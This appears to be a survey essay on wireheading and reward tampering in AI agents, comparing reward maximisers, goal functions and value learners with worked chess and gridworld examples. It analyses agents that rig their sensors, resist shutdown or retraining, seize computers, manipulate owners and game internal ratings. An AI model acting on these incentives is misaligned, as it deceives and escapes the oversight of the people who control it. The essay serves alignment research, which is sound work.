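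In the chess example, suppose the agent is losing badly and tapes a photograph of a won board over its camera. From then on, the camera shows a victory, but the history also includes the losing position and the taping. If U assigns only a 5% probability to a win given this whole history, it scores the history at 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9.

When an agent tampers on purpose, its own action is always part of the history. The hard part is recognising that action as tampering. In Dewey's design, the designer has to build this ability into U. Hibbard's agent learns to recognise tampering by experiment, when it finds that setting b to 1 breaks the connection between o and s. Both designs need the agent to have a correct account of how its sensors work.

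### From two examples to a general result

Hibbard says that he demonstrates his approach by examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. Everitt and colleagues likewise write that he solves the delusion box problem only "in specific cases." Both of his worlds are also unusual because the agent can predict the variables it is scored on but cannot influence them, so the examples do not show what an agent would do if it could also change the world to raise its score.

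Everitt and Hutter's proof for goal functions that ignore the sensor is more general, but it shows only that the agent gains nothing by deluding itself. In Hibbard's examples, the agent also loses information it needs. An agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would not have this loss, because it could calculate the state without further observations. Hibbard acknowledges this and replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will predict it perfectly.

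His reply does not cover every moment in a stochastic world. In the second example, the variable cannot change in three of every four steps. Once the agent has seen the new value, it neither gains nor loses by overriding its sensor until the next draw, so it still has no incentive to deceive itself. But an agent that does not currently need a sensor might disable it as a side effect of doing something useful.

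Everitt and Hutter also consider goal functions that depend slightly on the sensor. If the sensor's state can change a score by at most ε, it can change the expected value of an action by at most ε. The chess agent from earlier values honest play at 0.2. If ε is 0.05, losing the game and rigging the sensor is worth at most −0.95, so the agent still plays honestly.

Hibbard accepts that his agent needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. His point is that an agent with a bad model would have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. But an error about whether a sensor can be trusted might go unnoticed for a long time, unlike mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

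### Which incentives change

A goal function that scores the outside world removes the agent's incentive to raise a reading without changing what it is meant to measure. The agent no longer has a reason to rig its reward sensor, feed itself false images, or force a person to press the reward button. Its incentive to raise its score in other ways is unchanged.

For example, suppose either chess agent could raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9 by taking over other people's computers before the game. Suppose also that, in a different game, the operators would switch the machine off a quarter of the time if the agent let them, and that this counts as a loss. If the agent lets them, its chance of winning that game is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

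| Action | Chance of winning | Value to the reward maximiser | Value to the goal-function agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play honestly | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neglect the game and rig the sensor | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Take over other computers, then play | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Play, and allow the operators to switch it off | 0.45 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The two agents differ only in what they gain by rigging the sensor. Each would gain 0.6 by taking the computers and 0.3 by preventing the operators from switching it off. For the goal-function agent, taking the computers is now the best action in the table, because it does not benefit from rigging the sensor.

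Hibbard's book describes these remaining incentives at length. Being switched off or damaged would make an agent less able to achieve its goal, so it has reason to protect itself. More computing power and energy would help it, and it may take them from people or from other AI systems. Even an agent that only wants to win chess games might dismantle the world for material to build itself a larger brain for playing chess. An agent also has reason to keep its present goal function, because it judges any change by that function.

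An agent can also gain by limiting what others can do. In 1980 Hibbard wrote a program that played the board game Othello and learned how to weight different features of a position. It improved greatly when he added a feature that counted the moves open to the program and subtracted those open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

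The incentive that keeps Hibbard's agent from using the delusion box also leads it to gather information. An agent that loses points when it cannot see has reason to protect its sensors, improve them and add more. It also has reason to find out things that people would prefer to keep secret. The agent needs its own beliefs to be accurate, but it may do better if the people who could interfere with it are misinformed.

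Some writers have therefore treated a goal function as the more worrying design. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain in a note to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that their discussion of advanced AI's goals assumes an agent of the kind Dewey and Hibbard describe, whose function gives value to states of affairs, rather than a reward maximiser. They think a reward maximiser might hijack its own reward function, and might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. They may underrate reward maximisers, since Dewey argued that one able to plan would guard its equipment to keep its reward coming.

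Hibbard objects to calling these behaviours "drives", as the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro did, or "instrumental goals", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. He prefers "unintended instrumental actions", because the agent has no motive apart from its goal function and takes such an action only if this raises its expected score. Whether it will take resources from people therefore depends on its goal function. If the score rises with human health and well-being, the agent has no reason to take resources when doing so would make people worse off overall, whereas a function that scores only chess includes no penalty for taking them.

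## The view that tampering returns through the agent's inputs and beliefs

Hibbard and Dewey want the agent to score the state of the world rather than its own sensor readings. Sceptics reply that an agent never has direct access to that state. It has only its observations, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as a noisy and incomplete function of the hidden state, and a world model that may be wrong, like that of a pizza delivery drone with a mislabelled map.

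Once its model is fixed, the agent can learn about the state only through its history of actions and observations. Hibbard scores a history by averaging over the hidden states consistent with it, so the score depends only on the history and the model. Suppose the chess agent's camera shows a win, and the agent is 95% sure that nobody replaced the camera's feed before the agent was switched on. It scores this history at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. It would give the same score if it had lost and someone had replaced the feed, because its history would be the same.

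The sceptics infer that an agent that can influence its own history can also influence its own score. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function. A reader objected that a machine with only sensory data cannot easily tell real utility from apparent utility.

### A goal that five observations can fake

The sceptics' clearest support is Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box because its goal depends only on its observations. The agent scores 1 for reaching the goal, which it can do only once, and each step of delay halves that score.

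Let m be the number of actions needed to reach the goal honestly, and n the number of observations in the shortest sequence that satisfies it. If the agent programs the box to show that sequence, it expects at least P(DB) × 2⁻ⁿ, where P(DB) is again its confidence that the box exists. Without the box it expects at most 2⁻ᵐ. It must therefore prefer the box once

P(DB) > 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

If the goal takes 20 actions and 5 observations can fake it, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.001 to the box existing values the trick at 0.001/32, or about 0.00003, and the honest route at about 0.000001, roughly thirty times less.

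The steep discount on delay is the main reason an explicit goal looks far worse here than reward maximisation did in the earlier example, where the agent needed to be 71% sure of the box. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold would be 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. It would still be below 1, as it is whenever faking the goal is faster than reaching it.

Using the box is a greater disadvantage for this agent than for a reward maximiser, which can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations alone. The goal-seeking agent has to replace what it sees, so it can no longer observe the real world. If the environment can also rewrite the agent's program, Ring and Orseau expect the agent either to pursue its goal in the real world or to first find a safe place to use the box, for instance by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

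Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent that scores a point for each correct prediction of its next observation. It sets the box to show something predictable. The exception is a fourth agent, which seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. This agent learns nothing about the outside world from the box, because the box shows only what the agent programmed it to show. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent, at least in the ideal version that already knows its environment, will not consistently use the box.

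This exception weakens the sceptics' inference, because the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is also a function of its history. An agent scored on its history has a reason to delude itself only if delusion produces a history that scores well. The goal-seeking agent counts five images of a won game as a win wherever they came from, whereas Hibbard's agent also takes into account whether it produced them itself.

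### Utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter provide a general theory of such functions for AIXI. They prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function on histories. A function is continuous if a long enough initial part of the history fixes the score to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent that first presses a button at step t receives 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never presses receives nothing.

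The designer must also decide how to score histories that end early, because some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing observations. The missing probability can represent the agent's death or its ignorance of what comes next. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the ending is treated as death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing 1 is worth 1, so the agent chooses 1.

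On the other reading, the agent assumes the worst continuation that its ignorance allows. The lowest reward in this world is 1, so the agent expects a reward of at least 1 per step after the break. Always choosing 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. Its observations and hypotheses are the same under both readings. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

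Their theorem covers both continuous functions that take the camera at face value and those that discount a camera the agent has taped over, so it does not settle the dispute about tampering. An agent that discounts tampering also needs to model its sensors and memory as parts of the world, which is difficult for AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses cannot include AIXI itself. The paper studies a variant that predicts its own actions along with its perceptions. Researchers had usually assumed that this variant would fail, but nobody had proved it, and the paper obtains both positive and negative results.

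### Whether the two designs are the same

Other critics said that Dewey's distinction was empty. In an online thread begun by Tyler (2011), Curt Welch agreed that reward maximisers will wirehead, but asked whether Dewey even understood that he was himself defining reinforcement learning machines.

The two designs can imitate each other. Heinisch notes that a utility function can represent any reward system by adding up the rewards in the history. Conversely, one can define a reward that arrives at the last step and equals Dewey's function U applied to the whole history. An agent that maximises this reward ranks its actions exactly as Dewey's agent does. Critics added that, with suitable training, either kind of agent could produce any finite series of actions in response to given observations.

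In the chess example, suppose engineers compute U in a box beside a reward maximiser and send the result to the agent over a wire. While the wire is intact, the reward maximiser imitates Dewey's agent, and both value honest play at 0.2. If either agent could neglect the game, cut the wire and feed in a constant 1, the reward maximiser would value this plan at 1 and Dewey's agent would value it at −1, as with the rigged sensor.

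To make the agents match again, the engineers would have to define the reward as the output of U, regardless of what signal arrives over the wire. The "reward" would then be a goal function. Dewey similarly replied that a reward maximiser's rewards come from the environment, so nobody can make them equal to a formula by definition. The two agents therefore match only while the equipment works.

A commenter on Heinisch's post gives a more physical version of the objection, arguing that any real machine must compute some measure and select behaviour by the result, so it will always choose to change the measure. But Dewey's agent uses its present measure to rate every plan, including a plan to change that measure.

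### Parts that game the rest

This answer assumes that every part of the machine works as the decision rule describes. Stuart Armstrong questions this in *Superintelligence and wireheading*. He divides an agent into modules that estimate the state of the world, suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results and make the final decision. The agent as a whole has a goal over world states, but the decision module might become very good at predicting the ratings and act to get high ones. It could then choose actions that lead the rating module to give inflated ratings later, or rewire that module and then protect it.

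Armstrong also considers modules that fail without pursuing any goal. If a prediction module with a rough model of a human being were given far more computing power, it might start to mistake objects such as rocks and waterfalls for people and predict that they will answer questions. He expects most such failures to make the agent useless. But the agent could do great harm if the rating module failed while the other modules remained competent.

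A commenter asks why anyone would train the decision module to improve future ratings as well as the current decision. Suppose the agent has 101 decisions to make and its honest plans rate 0.2 each. A plan to rig the rating module rates −1, but each of the next 100 plans then rates 1. A module that takes the plan with the highest present rating chooses the honest plan, since 0.2 is more than −1. If the module instead adds up all the ratings it will receive, it rigs the rating module, because that totals 99 and honest plans total 20.2. The commenter thinks parts built to work together may still fail when one of them changes, but regards this as an ordinary engineering problem.

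A part of a system can game its ratings even if nobody designs it to do so. Yampolskiy recounts the case of Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to a good result. One rule that arose only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers. It received a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for every good result. The rule had no model of the world and made no plans, so evaluating plans by the present goal function does not prevent this kind of gaming. It can arise wherever a system credits its parts by a measure that they can influence.

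Other researchers treat this as a general problem for agents that are part of their environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that such an agent has to reason about itself as something made of parts, and that the parts can work against each other. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) classify the ways partially embedded versions of AIXI can wirehead and demonstrate them in simulations.

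### Tampering with the input

Everitt and colleagues give the most careful analysis of input tampering. In their model, the agent and the reward function both receive an observation instead of seeing the state directly. The observation depends on the state and on how task-relevant features appear in the observation. Some variation in how they appear is normal, as when a robot turns its head. An agent tampers with the input when it pushes this variation outside the range the designers intended. Holding a picture in front of the camera counts as tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

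*Clarifying wireheading terminology* traces this problem to partial observation, which is unavoidable for an agent that is part of its environment and also affects many agents that are not.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, which stays in place as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

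An agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with the reward function's camera if the agent has a separate camera of its own, because it can then corrupt the reward function's input and still see. Corrupting a shared camera would also impair the agent's own sight, which it may need.

One remedy is a reward function that takes in the whole history of actions and observations. It could give reward only while the agent follows a particular course, which in the grid means moving up one step, then right, then stopping. Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward function avoids the problem whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But they admit that this is impractical, because engineers who knew the right policy could program it directly.

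The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal by giving the reward function the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses for prediction. Observations then affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes. The problem is that a belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the predictive model that produced them.

Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number. After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would drop from 0.9 to 0.1 although nothing in the grid had changed, and the agent would now maximise its reward by ensuring that no diamond was in the goal area.

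Whether the agent has a reason to influence its model depends on how it plans. If it considers that a changed model would change its later choices, it may have a reason to keep its present model, and so to resist further training. It can also be built to plan as if its present model would choose all its future actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent built this way has no incentive to influence the model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

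Even this design solves input tampering only under further conditions. The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also represent progress on the task, which requires that observations sometimes reveal it. They do in the grid, where the agent's view is accurate at first and trying to add a fifth fake picture clears the others away. Training a model to predict observations therefore encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds.

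Everitt and colleagues accept the sceptics' premise that a belief state contains no more information than the history it summarises, so a function of histories can capture any task that a function of beliefs can. But the belief state contains everything the agent uses to plan. An agent that knows it has put fake diamonds in its view does not plan as if they were real, and a function that reads its beliefs correctly does not score them as real.

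### A function the agent can only estimate

Abram Demski has raised a harder case, in which the agent can only estimate its goal function and its actions influence that function. Suppose a robot must paint a hall in the colour its owner prefers. It has only blue paint, and it thinks there is a 60% chance the owner prefers blue, so painting the hall blue has an expected value of 0.6. But the robot could first persuade the owner to prefer blue. If its function refers to what the owner prefers when the work is finished, and the persuasion is sure to succeed, this plan has an expected value of 1.

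Scoring beliefs does not help here, because the robot's beliefs are correct. The owner will prefer blue once persuaded, and the robot's current model predicts this. The designers have to tie the function to something the robot cannot change, such as what the owner preferred before the robot said anything. Persuasion then leaves the value of blue paint at 0.6.

### Mistakes about tampering

Yampolskiy's survey of proposed protections reports a recent consensus that agents able to predict the results of changing themselves will choose not to wirehead. He rejects this view because no agent can predict perfectly. If an agent judges changes to its own reward function with 99% accuracy, one such decision in a hundred will be wrong. A machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would then go astray as soon as it started running.

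This overstates the danger, since few of those decisions would concern the agent's own goals, and it could decline any change it was unsure of. But if its errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63% after 100 such decisions and over 99% after 500.

The argument is stronger when applied to inputs, because an agent searches for the plan with the highest score. Suppose the chess agent considers 1,000 ways of altering its cameras. Its model correctly predicts that 99% of them are worthless, but wrongly predicts that the other ten would produce real victories. The agent scores each of those ten at 1, compared with 0.2 for honest play, so it picks one of them. A wider search would turn up more such errors.

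The agent has then tampered with its input by mistake, without any incentive to deceive itself. If a second camera shows the lost board, Dewey's agent lowers its estimate and has a reason to abandon the trick, whereas a reward maximiser carries on, and may have known about the lost board all along. But Dewey's agent can correct its mistake only if the trick has left some of its evidence uncorrupted.

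## The view that reward should be evidence about the goal

Advocates of value learning want an agent that people can steer with rewards but that has no reason to tamper with them. Their agent tries to maximise a goal function over world states, but it starts out uncertain which function is right and treats rewards as evidence about it. A reward of 1 after a chess game has no value in itself, but it is evidence that the designers like the board position the agent has reached.

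### Dewey's value learner

Dewey proposed this design in the same 2011 paper in which he argued against reward maximisers. *Learning What to Value* describes agents that can learn and maximise a goal function they do not know at the start, provided that the designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. Such an agent takes the action a with the largest value of

V(a) = Σ P(h|a) · P(U|h) · U(h), summed over all histories h and all candidate goal functions U.

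Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, P(h|a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, and U(h) is the score that U gives it. The designers have to supply P(U|h), the probability that U is the right function given that history.

The agent therefore judges each possible future by what it would believe about its goal in that future. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why this matters with a problem called "Cake or Death". An agent thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 under the function that favours it. It can also ask its programmers first, and it considers both answers equally likely. If it does not ask, its best plan is to cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Dewey's formula values asking and then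 doing whatever the answer favours at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

If the designers replace P(U|h) with the agent's present 50–50 belief, the agent still predicts that it will bake a cake if the programmers favour cake, but it values that cake at only 0.5 points and three deaths at 1.5. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 point, less than the 1.5 points for killing three people, so the agent kills them without asking. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

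London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under broad conditions, an agent that pauses to refine its values gains expected utility by its own standards.

The sum over U in Dewey's formula depends only on the history, so a value learner is equivalent to an agent with one fixed function of histories, the average of the candidate utility functions weighted by P(U|h). Protection against tampering has to come from the choice of P(U|h) or from a restriction on what the agent may do, because uncertainty about the goal is not enough by itself.

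### An inner reward and an observed reward

Everitt and Hutter turned Dewey's idea into a concrete design, value reinforcement learning, in which the evidence is an ordinary reward. They distinguish the inner reward, which is the score that the right goal function gives to the actual state, from the observed reward, r, which is the number that reaches the agent. In chess, for example, the inner reward could be the 1 that a judge awards after looking at the board and seeing a win. The two rewards are equal while the sensor works. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, the observed reward is 1 whatever the judge awards, and the agent never sees the inner reward.

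The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts states and observed rewards, as in the basic decision rules. C covers the goal: C(u) is the probability, before any reward arrives, that u is the right goal function. The agent can use C to work out how likely each reward would be if the sensor were honest:

C(r|s) = the sum of C(u) over all functions u with u(s) = r.

When a reward r arrives in state s, the agent discards every function that gives s a score other than r. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining functions so that they sum to 1. The result is C(u|s,r), its new belief about the goal.

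Everitt and Hutter's example has two candidate functions for a chess agent. Both give 0 to an undecided board. A lost board scores −1 under u₁ and 1 under u₂, which would suit an owner who wants a beginner to win. The agent gives u₁ a probability of 2/3 and u₂ 1/3. On a lost board, it therefore expects an accurate sensor to report −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If the sensor reports 1, the agent rules out u₁ and becomes certain that it was supposed to lose.

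### Why uncertainty alone does not help

The agent values an action by the score it expects under the goal function it will then believe in:

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · C(u|s,r) · u(s), summed over all s, r and u.

Everitt and Hutter prove that this always equals the reward maximiser's value for the same action. After reward r in state s, the only functions left are those with u(s) = r, so the average of u(s) over them is r. Substituting r for that average gives Σ B(s|a) · B(r|s) · r, which is the reward maximiser's rule.

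In the example, the agent can keep the game undecided, which is worth 0. Losing without tampering with the sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent can also lose and make the sensor always read 1. It would then see a lost board and a reward of 1, and conclude that losing was the goal and that it had succeeded. This plan is worth 1, so the agent chooses it, even though it currently thinks its owner probably does not want it to lose.

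The agent has tampered with its evidence so that the evidence supports the easiest goal to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter argue that simple versions of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goals from their behaviour, have the same weakness.

### The constraint that removes the incentive

B and C disagree about the rigged sensor. On a lost board with the sensor fixed at 1, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter use this disagreement to rule out tampering. They allow the agent to take an action only if

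B(r|s) = C(r|s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. They call such actions consistency-preserving. The agent takes the one with the highest V(a).

The proof that this removes the incentive is short. By Bayes' rule,

C(u|s,r) = C(u) · C(r|s,u) / C(r|s),

where C(r|s,u) is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. Before it acts, the agent can calculate the average probability it will give to u once it is in state s and has seen its reward. With every sum taken over r, this is

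Σ B(r|s) · C(u|s,r) = Σ C(r|s) · C(u) · C(r|s,u) / C(r|s) = C(u) · Σ C(r|s,u) = C(u).

The constraint justifies replacing B(r|s) with C(r|s), which then cancels. The last sum is 1 because u gives s exactly one score. So no allowed action changes the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to any goal function. Substituting this into the formula for V(a) gives

V(a) = Σ B(s|a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all s and u.

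The reward no longer affects how the agent ranks its allowed actions. It ranks them as a goal-function agent would if its function were the average of the candidates, weighted by C(u). In the example, the constraint forbids losing with the sensor fixed at 1, because 1 is not 1/3. A loss without tampering is still worth −1/3 and an undecided game is worth 0, so the agent keeps playing.

The agent can still learn under this constraint, which Everitt and Hutter compare to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door would break the constraint, because you would know in advance what you were going to see.

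With this design, the designers do not have to list the actions that count as tampering or find out from the agent's internal representation whether it believes its sensors are intact, both of which are difficult. They only need to ask the agent for probabilities. The test is imperfect because, as Everitt and Hutter note, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 can pass it. By their definition, such a sensor passes on the undecided board, where the reward is 0 either way. On the lost board, it would report 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, and so would fail. The agent gains nothing from tampering that passes the test, but it might still tamper by accident, and someone else might rig the sensor.

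The theorem also covers only one action and one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether it extends to longer sequences and how well it holds if B and C match only approximately. They explain that designers should not simply tell an agent to maximise the averaged function at every step, because each new reward would change the average and the agent would have a reason to avoid learning in order to protect its present function.

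### A test with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter also tested the design in a simulation. Each of its 20 states combined one of five conditions of the outside world with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always report −3, or always report 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate goal functions, and an agent could move directly to any state.

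The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent first had to infer C(u) from its predictions about reward, using two states in which the designers knew the sensor was accurate, and it did so with very little error. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed only states with an accurate sensor.

The method for finding C(u) may matter more than the agents' choices, which the theorem already predicts. In a state with an honest sensor, the probability of each reward must equal the combined probability of the goal functions that would give it. In the chess example, if the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 on a lost board with an honest sensor, C(u₁) must be 2/3. The undecided board can't be used to find C(u₁), because both functions score it 0. Designers therefore need to identify only enough honest states to tell the candidate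 functions apart.

In the simulation, a matching C(u) was certain to exist because Everitt and Hutter built the agent's predictions from a prior over the same ten functions. If an agent had learned its predictions from experience, there might be no matching prior over the functions its designers had thought of.

### Learners that steer their own lessons

The constraint is a version of a rule that Armstrong had proposed a year earlier. Suppose the agent in "Cake or Death" can predict that its programmers will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, its belief about the goal stays at 50–50, and causing three deaths still has an expected value of 1.5. So even an agent that uses Dewey's formula will avoid asking, because it already knows what the answer will be.

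A person who learned an ordinary fact this way would be irrational, since anyone who knows what a reliable source will report should already believe it. Armstrong applies the same standard to goals. Under his rule, "conservation of expected ethics", no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to a goal function. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already be certain that cake is right, so it gains nothing by staying silent. He adds that the rule must also hold given any particular fact, because an agent could otherwise avoid learning something like "the right goal is the harder one".

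Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this into a condition on how an agent learns. They call learning uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine which reward function is right and the agent's experience is only evidence about those facts. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is easier, so success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker and only 1 to one who wants to be a doctor.

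If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact, and the learning is uninfluenceable. But suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother because "banker" is the easier goal. The child would still ask her even if it meant losing 1 point whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

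Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition, unriggability, under which the agent cannot change the average of the functions it expects to learn. Their chess example shows that this is not enough. A coin decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent normally wants that colour to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it will want the other colour to win. White and black remain equally likely to be the colour it favours, so the average is unchanged. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's earlier rule would forbid this, because it must hold given any fact, including the result of the toss.

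### Counterfactual reward functions

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to define the reward function by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what the function is, but if it must maximise the function that will be there in an hour, it can write one itself. The designers can instead specify the function that would have been there in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

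They tested the idea in a simulated grid containing the two parents, a pile of money representing a career as a banker, and a stethoscope representing a career as a doctor. The agent lost 0.1 points for each move. The counterfactual learner used the function it would have learned by going straight to the mother, so her answer defined the right goal. The ordinary learner gave the two careers equal weight until it asked a parent, then adopted the answer of the first one it asked. The agents learned by trial and error over 1,000 training runs for each set-up. The table gives their scores by the mother's standard.

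| What the parents will say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Each answers either way with equal probability | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 on average | Asks the mother: 5.0 on average |
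| Both give the same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 on average | Asks the father: 5.2 on average |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner chooses not to ask them. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10 points, so it expects 4.9 points without asking, compared with less than 1 if it hears the answer. The two learners do equally well only when the parents are sure to agree.

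Everitt and colleagues describe the same design in general terms. The designers choose a fixed, safe way of behaving, and the agent maximises the reward function that people would have given it if it had behaved that way. The agent can estimate this function from experience if people revise reward functions in much the same way in the real and the imagined case. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined case.

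### Direct learning and assistance games

The other uninfluenceable design that Everitt and colleagues analyse is direct learning. The agent tries to maximise the reward function that its designers intended. It never observes this function, so it uses what people tell or show it as evidence. It cannot change what the designers intended, and falsifying the evidence would only mislead it about the function it is trying to maximise. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. One assumption is that the evidence affects the world only through the agent's choices. An agent that seeks better evidence could still be dangerous, since it might forcibly interrogate people about their preferences.

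The best-known form of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. Researchers now often call these problems assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines them as follows. At each step a person acts, and a robot watches and then acts. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the person's goal θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot updates its beliefs about θ from what the person does, and both try to maximise their expected total reward.

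An assistance game gives the robot more evidence about the goal than a single number. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, explain that an agent with only a reward signal has almost no chance of telling a good situation from a bad one with a corrupted signal, because both predict the same rewards. From a person's action, the robot can also learn about situations other than the present one, such as the results the person is trying to reach, and it can check these sources against each other. But Everitt and Hutter also cite an environment in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails to prevent an agent from corrupting its data.

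Assistance games are hard to solve exactly because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, but recent work has made some progress. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a system called AssistanceZero gave useful help in the building game Minecraft, where the person's goal could be any one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal behaviour when they interact repeatedly.

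### What the designers still have to write

The main objection to value learning is that designers must still specify a prior over goal functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a direct learner cannot learn this rule from its data, because it never observes the intended reward function and so cannot check how people's behaviour relates to it. Designers often assume that people are roughly rational, and so more likely to take actions that better serve their goals. But this assumption does not hold for evidence that the agent has corrupted. In an example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question, and the supervisor answers "paperclips". A good rule would give this answer no weight, because the supervisor would probably have said the same whatever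 they wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with uninfluenceable learning. If people can change the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly rig it, so the designers must decide a lot in advance. Even the rule "ask a parent" requires them to define "asking" and "parent".

The prior can also be wrong in a way that no reward will correct. Everitt and Hutter's set of candidates might include a goal function whose score is whatever the sensor reports. Every reward agrees with this function, whether or not the sensor is rigged, just as every reward agrees with Cohen's proximal model. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the function may do little harm if its prior probability is small enough. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that people may have no single utility function for an agent to learn. If some human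 values cannot be compared on one scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, none of the candidates is right, and an agent that is uncertain only about which candidate is right does not allow for this possibility.

Defenders reply that a prior and a rule for evidence are easier to write than a goal function. The abstract of a draft of Dewey's paper, which Tyler posted online, describes the design conditions for value learners as "in some ways less demanding" than those for other designs. In value reinforcement learning, the designers only have to include the right goal function among the candidates, without knowing which one it is. Honest rewards then eliminate any other candidate that disagrees with it about a state the agent visits. The designers can also work out the prior from a few honest states, as in the simulation.

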